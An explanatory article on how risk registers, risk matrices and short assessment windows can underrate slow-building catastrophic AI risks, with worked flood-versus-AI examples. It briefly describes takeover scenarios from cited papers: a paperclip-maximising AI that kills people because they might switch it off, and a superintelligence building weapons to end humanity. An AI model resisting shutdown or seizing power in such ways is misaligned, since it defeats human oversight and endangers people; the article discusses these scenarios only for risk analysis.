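# How time horizons in risk registers affect slow-building catastrophic AI risks

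## Risk registers and slow-building AI risks

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong, with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each risk. Governments keep registers of risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, and companies keep them for fraud, data breaches and failing suppliers. Organisations can't act on every risk at once, so they use the ratings to decide where to direct money and attention. Most ratings are based on how likely a risk is and how much harm it would do. Many organisations also have rules about time, such as rating only what might happen in the next few years or listing long-term problems separately. These rules could greatly affect how organisations treat catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), since some of the harm that researchers worry about would take years to build up.

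### What a register contains and who uses it

The official definitions are loose. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US government's standards institute, cites two of them. The White House budget office calls a register "a repository of risk information", and the international standards body ISO calls it a "record of information about identified risks". The columns are more informative. The NIST template has twelve, and the guidance fills them in for an invented organisation whose most urgent entry looks like this:

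| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2 |
| Priority | 1 |
| Description | An outside attacker uses ransomware to make the financial systems unavailable |
| Category | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.9 |
| Exposure rating | 80% (High) |
| Type of response | Mitigate |
| Cost of response | $3.7 million |
| Response | Divide the internal network into segments; improve backup plans |
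| Owner | Jemima Daugherty (backup: Carly Hickman) |
| Status | Open |

The exposure rating is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which NIST rounds to 80%. This percentage is not a probability, because the impact figure is a score. Another entry in the same invented register is the theft of a computer from the reception area. Its likelihood of 0.75 and impact of 0.1 give an exposure of 7.5%, rated "Low", and the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it.

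The template has no column for the period that the likelihood covers. A 90% chance of a ransomware attack within one year is a very different claim from a 90% chance within ten, and the entry doesn't show which one its writer meant.

Staff who know a particular system or department write the entries in its risk register. NIST describes how an organisation then merges these registers, converts them to a common format and draws up a "risk profile", a ranked selection of the most significant risks. Senior executives use the profile to decide which risks to address, who is responsible for them and how to allocate resources, so a risk that lower-level staff give a low rating may never reach the people who control the budget.

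British departments divide the work similarly under *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the government's guidance for public bodies. The board decides how much risk the department is willing to take. The accounting officer, the department's most senior official, sets up the system for managing risks. Line managers are responsible for individual risks and run the controls day to day, and internal auditors check the result.

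The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a government-wide security assessment, intended for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It covers 95 risks, counting a few linked scenarios separately. Local bodies also keep risk registers.

### Likelihood, impact and the matrix

In most registers, each risk gets a likelihood category and an impact category rather than decimals like those in the ransomware entry, and is then plotted on a grid called a risk matrix. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) explains how to build one, as part of a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from older industries. An organisation defines two scales, usually of three to five steps each, and states the time horizon the likelihood scale covers. It then gives every cell of the grid a priority, and may attach rules to the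 priorities, for example that managers must always treat a risk in the top category on both scales. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the matrix to AI companies, but warn that the ultimate catastrophic risks may be extremely hard to place on it.

The British matrix has five steps on each side. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), impact runs from minor to catastrophic, and the likelihood categories are:

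| Score | Chance of occurring within the assessment window |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Assessors consider malicious acts over two years and all other risks over five. They rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They give a future pandemic a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a grid used by a local emergency-planning body in England, has the same likelihood bands and adds overall ratings of low, moderate, severe and critical.

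Category numbers of this kind form an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without showing how far apart they are. On the British bands, a risk with a likelihood score of 4 is at least 5 times as likely as a risk with a score of 2 (5% against 1%), and could be 125 times as likely (25% against 0.2%). The impact and priority scales are also ordinal. Koessler and Schuett point out that two risks in the lowest priority category don't necessarily add up to one risk in the category above. Averaging the category numbers, or multiplying a 4 by a 5 and ranking the risk by the product, treats them as measured quantities. This is one of several ways a matrix can put risks in the wrong order.

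### Decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes

The best-known AI catastrophe scenarios are sudden. In the standard thought experiment, engineers tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it eliminates people because they might switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions, none existential alone, wear down the resilience of economies and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a serious problem.

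In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) breaks both sudden and slow-building catastrophes into steps. In the sudden case, developers build and deploy a superintelligent AI, the AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Chin takes this sequence from a work of fiction and concedes that some readers will find the details unrealistic. People who worry about a takeover usually argue from general premises about powerful goal-seeking systems and spend less effort on the physical steps involved.

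In the gradual case, organisations widely adopt AI because it is useful. It displaces people from paid work, many can no longer afford basic necessities, and humans eventually lose control over how they live. For example, a haulage firm might let an AI system plan its routes, then negotiate with its suppliers, then decide whom to hire. Competitors do the same because they would otherwise lose on price. A ministry starts using similar systems to draft its rules because its own staff can't keep pace with the firms they regulate. Fifteen years later, a government that wanted to take back those decisions might find that few people still knew how to make them and that the economy couldn't withstand the interruption. Each delegation could have been defended at the time, and most could have been reversed in the first year.

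The remedies also differ. For the sudden case, Chin places the main safeguards early, when developers could still halt work on a dangerous system. Early safeguards are hard to apply in the gradual case because the danger comes from a product people want, so most of the protection has to come later, in how society adapts to it. None of this establishes how likely either catastrophe is. Chin assigns no probabilities, and Kasirzadeh supports her hypothesis with a scenario and an analysis of how systems fail. These can show that the hypothesis is coherent, but not that such a catastrophe is under way.

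"Slow-building" is broader than "accumulative". It covers risks whose harm accumulates over years and risks whose probability rises from year to year. A decisive takeover could be the second kind. If present systems have almost no chance of carrying one out, and each more capable generation has a somewhat better chance, the yearly probability rises even though no harm has occurred.

A risk can also build slowly and strike suddenly. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights have been weakening societies for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which more resilient societies might have withstood, hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, unrest spreads, and governments that have lost public trust fail to coordinate a response.

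The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a small precedent. One large sell order set off high-frequency trading algorithms, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in under half an hour. As Chin notes, the collapse took minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. The crash killed no one and the market recovered, so it is weak evidence of how bad such an episode could get. But it shows that whether an assessor calls a risk sudden or gradual can depend on whether they look only at the half hour of the crash or also at the years before it.

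### Harm without a single event

Entries in a risk register usually need to name an event. The UK Government's Orange Book has organisations state a risk as a cause, an event and a consequence, such as poor management of a supplier (cause), a failure to plan for that supplier's collapse (event) and a loss of service (consequence). The event is hard to specify when harm is gradual. When Chin fits gradual loss of control into a similar three-part form, the "event" is AI displacing human labour, a process that could run for decades.

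Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why slow-building harm is hard to see. First, it lacks a striking moment. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, but a slow change in how much someone relies on the chatbot leaves no comparable trace. Second, causes are hard to separate. If a person grows more isolated while using an AI assistant, it may be unclear whether the use is causing the isolation or resulting from it. Third, measurement takes more work, because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period of observation before they can detect a change. The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for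 the user to consider any other view of the quarrel. Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate such harms when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

Li and colleagues wrote a position paper, reasoning from research on social media to mechanisms worth investigating in AI. They do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful in general, and they cite evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness for a while. Most of their examples are far smaller than a catastrophe, although they allow that accumulated effects may contribute to one later. Their point about visibility still applies to risk registers. An assessor who has to estimate the chance that gradual loss of control will "occur" within five years has no obvious way to answer, because parts of the process may already be under way and there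 may never be a date on which it occurs.

### Slow-building, distant and unlikely

Many risks have only one of these three properties, though the three are easy to confuse. The UK Government guide rates a nationwide power cut in Britain as unlikely, but one could happen tomorrow and would come without warning. Resistance to antibiotics builds slowly, but it is already happening, so it is neither distant nor unlikely. Some older computers store the date in a format that runs out in January 2038. That failure is years away, but it will be abrupt and nearly certain on any machine that nobody has fixed.

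A risk's speed is also distinct from its proximity. Koessler and Schuett mention "velocity", the speed at which a risk would materialise, as something an assessor might take into account, whereas proximity is how soon the harm will arrive. The UK Government's Orange Book says that risk analysis should consider "time-related factors" but doesn't specify which ones. Gradual loss of control may already have begun, but its worst stage may be decades away, and the probability that it reaches that stage is unknown. An assessor who marks it "long-term" and then treats it as improbable has made a separate judgement about probability, perhaps without noticing.

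Organisations nonetheless sort risks by time, and "temporal tiering" is a convenient label for any rule that sorts, scores or admits them according to when or how fast their harm is expected. The label is descriptive and not an established term of risk management. It appears neither in the glossary of the NIST guidance nor among the Orange Book's definitions. Temporal tiering takes four forms:

- A short assessment window restricts the likelihood question to a fixed period, such as the next five years in UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the work of Britain's public health protection agency.
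- A proximity score raises the rating of a risk the sooner its harm is due.
- A separate list moves long-term risks into a document of their own, as with the 26 risks in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).
- An entry test admits only risks of a certain shape, typically discrete events that call for an emergency response, and a gradual harm can fail it however large the harm is.

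## How a risk matrix compresses and misorders risks

A risk matrix can rank a rare catastrophe below a common and much smaller loss even when the organisation has no special rules about time. Some errors that seem to result from a short assessment window therefore come from the matrix itself, and they are easiest to see when the window is held fixed.

### A flood and a slow AI risk

Suppose a government is comparing two risks. A major flood has a 4% chance of happening in any year and would cost £10bn. An AI catastrophe would cost £1,000bn. Its probability is 0.02% in the first year but doubles every year as AI systems become more capable. These numbers are invented for illustration.

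The government's assessors look five years ahead and use the British likelihood bands, in which a 2 means a chance of 0.2% to 1% and a 4 means 5% to 25%. The chance of at least one flood in that time is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%, so the flood gets a 4 for likelihood. The yearly probabilities of the AI catastrophe are 0.02%, 0.04%, 0.08%, 0.16% and 0.32%, which come to 0.62%, so it gets a 2. For impact, the assessors give the flood a 4 and the AI catastrophe a 5, the highest category. They then multiply each risk's likelihood score by its impact score.

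| | Flood | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over five years | 18.5% | 0.62% |
| Likelihood category | 4 | 2 |
| Cost | £10bn | £1,000bn |
| Impact category | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Expected loss | £1.8bn | £6.2bn |

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The AI risk has more than three times the expected loss of the flood but gets a much lower score, which is a ranking error.

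Expected loss is a fair standard for checking a grid of likelihood against impact, because the grid is normally meant to approximate it. It isn't the only reasonable standard. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes, which likelihood and impact leave out. A government that especially wanted to avoid ruinous losses would rank the AI risk even further ahead.

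### What a sound matrix would have to look like

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known mathematical critique of matrices, examines when the colours on a grid agree with the quantities behind them, taking risk to be likelihood multiplied by impact. They can never agree completely. A 10% chance of losing £20m and a 20% chance of losing £10m are equally large risks, and plotting all risks of that size gives a curve that slopes downwards across the grid. Cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so no arrangement of them can follow the curve.

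Cox therefore settled for three weaker conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through his proofs, explains them for a matrix whose lowest category is green and whose highest is red:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and impact can't take a risk straight from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
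- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. A grid can't manage this for every colour, so Cox requires it only of red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and the intermediate colours absorb whatever is left over.

These modest-sounding requirements rule out many matrix designs. Weak consistency alone means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and a red cell sits directly above a green cell, with the boundary at a likelihood of 0.5. A risk in the green cell might have a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 0.74, which multiply to 0.36. A risk in the red cell might have 0.51 for both, which gives 0.26, so the green risk is larger.

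Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left-hand column. The bottom row starts at a likelihood of zero, so every cell in it contains some risks close to zero, however severe the impact. Those risks are smaller than many in the green corner cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

With the other two conditions added, Cox's theorem follows. All the cells in the bottom row and the left-hand column must be green, and no cell in the second row or second column can be red. For a three-coloured 3×3 or 4×4 matrix, that leaves exactly one possible colouring. The 4×4 version is:

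| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 (lowest) | Green | Green | Green | Green |

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), a review that lists 24 faults, states that a 5×5 matrix has two possible colourings. These results assume evenly spaced scales.

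The theorem means that a designer who accepts weak consistency can't colour the bottom row red, even for a risk that would kill everyone, if the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, as the British band of "below 0.2%" does. A 0.19% chance of losing £1,000bn therefore can't be red, although its expected loss of £1.9bn is slightly more than the flood's. On an evenly spaced grid, the second row, where the AI risk sits, can't be red either, but the flood's cell can. A cautious designer could colour the catastrophic end of the bottom row red anyway, but that cell would then also include risks with almost no chance of happening.

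Even the permitted colourings can't reliably order most pairs of risks, because weak consistency guarantees the order only when one risk is red and the other green. If hazards were spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of random pairs would have one red and one green risk on the 3×3 matrix, and about 22% on the 4×4. Cox reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%. Many of the other pairs are ties. Cox calls it range compression when the tied risks differ greatly in size.

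### When the ratings do worse than chance

A risk matrix can be worse than a coin toss at identifying the larger of two risks if likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the example Cox used to show this. The matrix has two categories, low and high, on each axis. It rates a hazard as low risk if both are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Every hazard's frequency equals a fixed constant minus its severity.

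In one example, each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both axes at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 then has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix rates it medium, and its true size is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, but its true size is 0.14, four times as large. The matrix misorders every pair of medium and low hazards in this example, because all the medium ones are smaller than 0.125 and all the low ones are larger. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this.

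In real registers, the more frequent risks are probably the less severe ones. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer. There is also a selection effect, because an organisation facing a risk that was both frequent and catastrophic would have dealt with it or would no longer exist, and few people bother to record risks that are both rare and trivial. That leaves frequent small losses, such as stolen laptops, and rare huge ones, such as pandemics. The flood and the AI catastrophe also fit this pattern.

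It is less clear how often this causes ranking errors in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian frequency figures from 1987 to 1996. Epstein–Barr virus was present in about 90% of donors and had a low severity, while HIV was present in about one in a million and had a very high severity. Across all 12, the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, and critics of matrices expect ranking errors when this correlation is strongly negative. Yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly. Ranking errors appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium risks, but rated a real virus with a size of 3 as low.

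The blood data are better evidence for range compression than for ranking errors. The low category contained infections whose risks ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. The test of ranking errors was limited because no infections fell into the two highest risk categories and the researchers judged severity themselves, in powers of ten. Cox's result shows that a matrix can do worse than chance, but it doesn't justify assuming that most registers do.

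### The top category has no ceiling

The highest category on an impact scale usually has no upper limit. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the oil-industry magazine JPT of a 2013 paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes a matrix in which any loss above $20m counts as "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss of $50bn, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would also score 6, although it is 2,500 times the $20m threshold.

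This is the main reason the AI risk scores so low compared with the flood. It would cost 100 times as much, but its impact category is only one step higher. If it cost £100,000bn, its expected loss would be £620bn and its score would still be 10. Compression is therefore worst at the top of the scale, where a catastrophe planner most needs to tell risks apart.

A likelihood axis with no upper limit causes the same problem in the other direction. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, "frequent". A one-ounce spill is a negligible hazard, so the first fault counts as a medium risk. A 10-pound spill would be marginal or critical, so the second counts as a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week,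 more than five times as much as the large one.

Compression can also hide the benefit of reducing a risk. Suppose a safety programme halved the five-year probability of the AI catastrophe, from 0.62% to 0.31%. That would cut the expected loss by £3.1bn, which is more than the government would gain by preventing the flood. But both probabilities fall in the same likelihood band, so the score would stay at 10, and an official whose job was to lower scores could not use it to show that the spending had achieved anything.

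Colours add to this problem. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people in their studies were biased towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work, showed the strongest bias. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

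### What goes wrong with the arithmetic

Because category numbers are only ordinal, multiplying them can reverse the order of two risks. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-step scales, the car scores 6 (impact 2, frequency 3) and the plane scores 4 (impact 4, frequency 1). The car therefore ranks higher, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, but the correct figure of 26 strengthens his point.

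A matrix's ranking can also depend on whether low or high numbers stand for the more serious risks, though neither convention is wrong. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at 30 oil-industry papers that used matrices, and found that five gave more serious risks lower numbers while the rest gave them higher ones. If the government numbered its categories from 1 for the worst, the flood would score 2 × 2 = 4 and the AI catastrophe 4 × 1 = 4, so the flood's clear lead would become a tie even though neither risk had changed. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from a talk by Bratvold in which reversing the scale changed whether severe losses or a blowout ranked first.

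A risk's score also depends on where the category boundaries are set. If the line between likelihood categories 2 and 3 were at 0.6% instead of 1%, the AI risk would move up a category and its score would rise from 10 to 15. Thomas and his co-authors systematically varied the category widths, and JPT reports that the ranking depended on the width in most of the scoring arrangements they tried. They found no established rules for choosing the width.

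A single cell also can't show how unsure the assessors are. An assessor might reasonably believe that the five-year probability of an AI catastrophe is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. That range covers four of the five British likelihood bands, but the assessor still has to pick one, and a reader of the matrix can't distinguish this guess from a confident estimate based on a century of flood records. Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so such guesses may drift towards the middle. That could raise or lower a catastrophic risk's rating, depending on whether the likelihood or the impact shifts.

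### How well people read a matrix

Very little research had tested whether people understand risk matrices before Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The experiments used the likelihood bands from the National Risk Register. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required them to compare the risks, such as which of two risks a council had reduced the most.

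In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 of the 18 right on average. People who read the text got 7.2, a difference too small to rule out chance. Making the cells larger towards the top right, as a reminder that the steps grow, raised the average slightly, to 7.75.

Changing the labels helped far more. In the second experiment, some participants saw the categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw them numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 to reflect the fivefold difference between one likelihood band and the next. The first group averaged 7.6 out of 18 and the second 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading numbers straight off the axis. Still, 10.4 is not a high score, and these displays were simple compared with a full national register.

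Most participants had never used a matrix, and those who had did comparatively well with the standard design, so professionals may read matrices better than these averages suggest. The experiments also tested comprehension, not whether organisations that use matrices protect themselves better. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none.

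### The case for using a matrix anyway

Practitioners tend to defend matrices for how they help a meeting. Julian Talbot (2018) credits them with prompting robust discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He says they also help to keep a workshop on track, bring some consistency to priorities and summarise complicated information. They take little effort too, since a group can fill one in without building a model. In a reply to the critics, Talbot objects that studying a poorly defined matrix without its inputs doesn't reflect how people use one. Cox himself did not call for a ban, but advised caution and careful explanation of the judgements behind the ratings.

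These are good reasons to hold the workshop, but Cox's results still apply when someone later sorts the register by its ratings. Executives who see only the top-rated entries never hear the workshop discussion. Vatanpour and colleagues, who also oppose giving up matrices altogether, sensibly argue that a rating can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it.

Another common defence of risk matrices is that there is too little data for anything more precise. Wall replies that experts who choose a category are still estimating a probability and a loss, with all the usual biases, and must also interpret vague labels. He thinks their time would be better spent helping to build a quantitative model. That seems right for earthquakes, his example, because geologists have data on how often they happen, but it is less obviously right for AI catastrophes, where experts might not agree on what the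 model should contain.

The more technical defence is that these are faults of badly designed matrices. Primatech, for example, advises designers to avoid ranking errors by mapping likelihood and severity carefully onto the ratings. Some matrices also don't multiply category numbers. The scores in a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces are weighted sums, with a weight of 0.4 on likelihood and 0.6 on impact. Many matrices have logarithmic bands, in which each category covers values several times as large as the category below. Adding category numbers makes mathematical sense on such a scale. If each step multiplies the value by five, then going up two steps on one axis and three on the other, five steps in total, multiplies the risk by 5⁵.

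The flood and the AI catastrophe can show how much such repairs help. Suppose each impact category's upper limit is five times that of the category below, and category 4 runs from £5bn to £25bn. If the scale did not stop at category 5, a cost of £1,000bn would fall into category 7.

| Method | Flood | AI catastrophe | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the category numbers | 16 | 10 | Flood |
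| Add the category numbers | 8 | 7 | Flood |
| Use the US Army weights | 4.0 | 3.8 | Flood |
| Extend the impact scale and multiply | 16 | 14 | Flood |
| Extend the impact scale and add | 8 | 9 | AI catastrophe |
| Compare expected losses | £1.8bn | £6.2bn | AI catastrophe |

Adding the numbers and extending the scale correct the ranking only when done together. Cox's objection still applies to the repaired matrix, since two risks in neighbouring cells can be in the wrong order, but the errors are now at most a few steps of five rather than a factor of thousands.

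Risk matrices can also overrate rare catastrophes. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on industrial hazard studies, reports chemical-plant engineers' experience with corporate matrices that ranked severe but unlikely accidents too high and led to demands for safeguards that may not have been warranted. This can happen when a designer who is frightened of explosions colours the whole high-severity side of the grid red, however unlikely the accidents are.

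The extended scale has a drawback too, because it works only if assessors are willing to estimate that the AI catastrophe would cost between £625bn and £3,125bn. A category called "catastrophic" is appealing mainly because it doesn't require such an estimate. Once assessors have settled on a range that narrow, they could multiply it by the probability directly.

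## How a short assessment window hides a rising risk

The five-year window in the flood example leaves out most of the AI risk, because the yearly probability of the AI catastrophe keeps doubling after the fifth year. If the government looked two or ten years ahead instead, the comparison would change a great deal, even with the same yearly estimates for both risks.

### From yearly probabilities to a window

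The easiest way to find the chance that something happens at least once is to work out the chance that it never does. If the probability in the first year is p₁, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − p₁. The chance of getting through n years is the product of n such terms, and the cumulative probability is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ)

If the yearly probability p is constant, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a window of n years, so p alone is enough to calculate the risk over any window. A flood with a 4% yearly probability happens once in 25 years on average, and its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Engineers have long used this calculation to design dams and dikes.

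Adding the yearly probabilities works well while they are small, but it overstates the total risk when they are large. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013), a paper on engineering for a changing climate, shows that if the yearly probabilities over a century add up to 100%, the chance of at least one event is only about 63%.

The formula assumes that the years are independent, or else that each pₜ is the chance in year t given that nothing has happened yet. This assumption needs some care with AI, because if systems are more dangerous than assessors think this year, they probably will be next year too. Suppose the true yearly probabilities are equally likely to be double those in the example or zero. The average for each year is unchanged, but the ten-year probability of the AI catastrophe falls from 19.1% to 17.8%, which is a small correction compared with the effect of the assessment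 window.

When the yearly probability of an event rises, no single figure applies to every year. Rootzén and Katz illustrate this with warm winters in Fort Collins, Colorado. They extrapolated the trend in past temperatures and estimated a 10% chance of at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 in which the temperature never falls to 24°F or below. The chance of such a winter in a given year rises from negligible in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100. Someone who assessed only the first five years would have found almost no risk.

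One remedy is to state which years a structure will be in service, as well as how many. In a made-up example with slowly worsening floods, a dike must withstand a water level of 11.5 metres to keep the chance of flooding at 5% between 2015 and 2064. For the next 50 years, 2065 to 2114, it must withstand 12.6 metres. An engineer who assumed the climate would stay as it was in 2015 would choose 10.9 metres for both periods.

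Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, warn that ignoring an upward trend can lead analysts to grossly overestimate how long a system will last. They recommend hazard functions, which describe how a failure rate changes over time. Medical researchers use these to study survival after a diagnosis, and manufacturers use them to predict when parts will wear out, but Read and Vogel found that natural hazards researchers had rarely used them.

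### The flood and the AI catastrophe over three windows

The table uses the same yearly probabilities, costs and British likelihood bands as before, and changes only the window.

| | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flood | 7.8% | 18.5% | 33.5% |
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.06% | 0.62% | 19.1% |
| Score of flood | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
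| Score of AI catastrophe | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Expected loss from flood | £0.8bn | £1.8bn | £3.4bn |
| Expected loss from AI catastrophe | £0.6bn | £6.2bn | £191bn |

Going from two years to ten makes the flood about four times as likely and the AI catastrophe more than 300 times as likely.

Over two years, the flood has the larger expected loss, so it would rank first even with a perfect matrix or none at all. Over five years, the AI catastrophe has the larger expected loss, and the matrix ranks the risks incorrectly. Over ten years, the matrix gives the two risks the same rating, although the AI catastrophe's expected loss is 57 times the flood's. A longer window therefore helps, but using the matrix removes much of the benefit.

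Assessors can't get the ten-year figure by scaling up the five-year one. If they assumed that the next five years had the same 0.62% risk as the first five, they would get 1.2% over ten years, about a fifteenth of the correct figure.

All of this depends on how fast the risk grows, and annual doubling is a steep assumption that can't hold for long, since the yearly probability would pass 100% in year 14. Three gentler assumptions give quite different results:

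- If the yearly probability stayed at 0.02%, the flood would have the larger expected loss over all three windows.
- If it grew by 20% a year, the AI catastrophe would still be behind at five years (£1.5bn against £1.8bn) but ahead at ten (£5.2bn against £3.4bn).
- If it doubled until year five and then levelled off at 0.32%, the ten-year expected loss would be £22bn. That is far more than the flood's but only about a ninth of the £191bn in the table.

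The last case shows a problem with using a longer window. The two versions are identical for five years, so evidence from those years about how often catastrophes happen can't distinguish them. An assessor who looks ten years ahead has to make assumptions about how AI will develop, and the size of the risk estimate will depend heavily on those assumptions. The ranking stays the same in this example, but in other cases it might not.

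### Can regular updates make up for a short window?

Governments revise their registers, so a risk outside the window today should fall inside it later. This is probably the best defence of a short window, and the example gives it some support. If assessors repeated the five-year assessment every year, the AI catastrophe would score 15 at the start of year two, just below the flood's 16. It would overtake the flood at the start of year five, when its probability over the following five years reaches 9.6%. With a two-year window, it would not overtake the flood until the start of year eight.

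Whether that is soon enough depends on how long it takes to respond to the risk. Suppose an effective safeguard takes five years to build, the government starts building it only when the AI catastrophe outranks the flood, and the doubling continues in the meantime.

| When work starts | When the safeguard is ready | Chance that the catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Start of year 6 | 0.6% |
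| When a five-year window puts AI first | Start of year 10 | 9.9% |
| When a two-year window puts AI first | Start of year 13 | 62% |

If the safeguard took only a few months, the delay would matter much less. Updating also works only if the assessors notice that the yearly probability is rising. They can't learn this by counting past catastrophes, because in most versions of the scenario none will have happened.

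### The assessment window and the consequence window

So far the full £1,000bn has counted whenever the catastrophe fell inside the window. But assessors also have to decide how long after an event to keep counting its harm. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues point out that risk analysts often leave this unstated. They propose τ (tau) for the assessment window, the time over which analysts watch for events, and η (eta) for the consequence window, the time after each event over which analysts count its consequences.

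Their main illustration is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Falling trees and flooding killed some people directly, but others died later because of damaged infrastructure and poor water. There were 534 more deaths in the first month after the storm than in the same period of previous years, and 1,654 more in the first six months. Researchers dispute the death toll, but Logan and colleagues leave out that uncertainty to keep the example simple. An analyst who stopped counting after a month would record less than a third of the six-month total. The analyst's estimate of expected deaths from similar hurricanes in the future would fall by the same proportion, however many years ahead it covered.

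Some assessors may stop counting harm on the same date that the window for the event closes, perhaps without having thought about it. Logan and colleagues write this as η = τ − t, where τ is the length of the window, t is the time of the event, and η is the time left to count its consequences. Assessors who do this count almost five years of consequences for a disaster in the first month of a five-year window, and almost none for an identical disaster in the last month. This rule is particularly bad for a risk that becomes more likely every year, because the event is most likely to happen when there is least time left to count the harm.

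A long assessment window doesn't guarantee a long consequence window. Logan and colleagues describe a 1992 study that estimated the chance of a volcanic eruption disrupting the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, within 10,000 years. The study did not cover how such an eruption would affect people.

The effects of the two windows can compound. Suppose the £1,000bn cost of the AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the 20 years after it begins, while the whole cost of the flood falls in the first year. An assessor who counts only the first year of harm would put the cost of the AI catastrophe at £50bn.

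| Assessment window | AI: one year of harm counted | AI: 20 years of harm counted | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £0.03bn | £0.6bn | £0.8bn |
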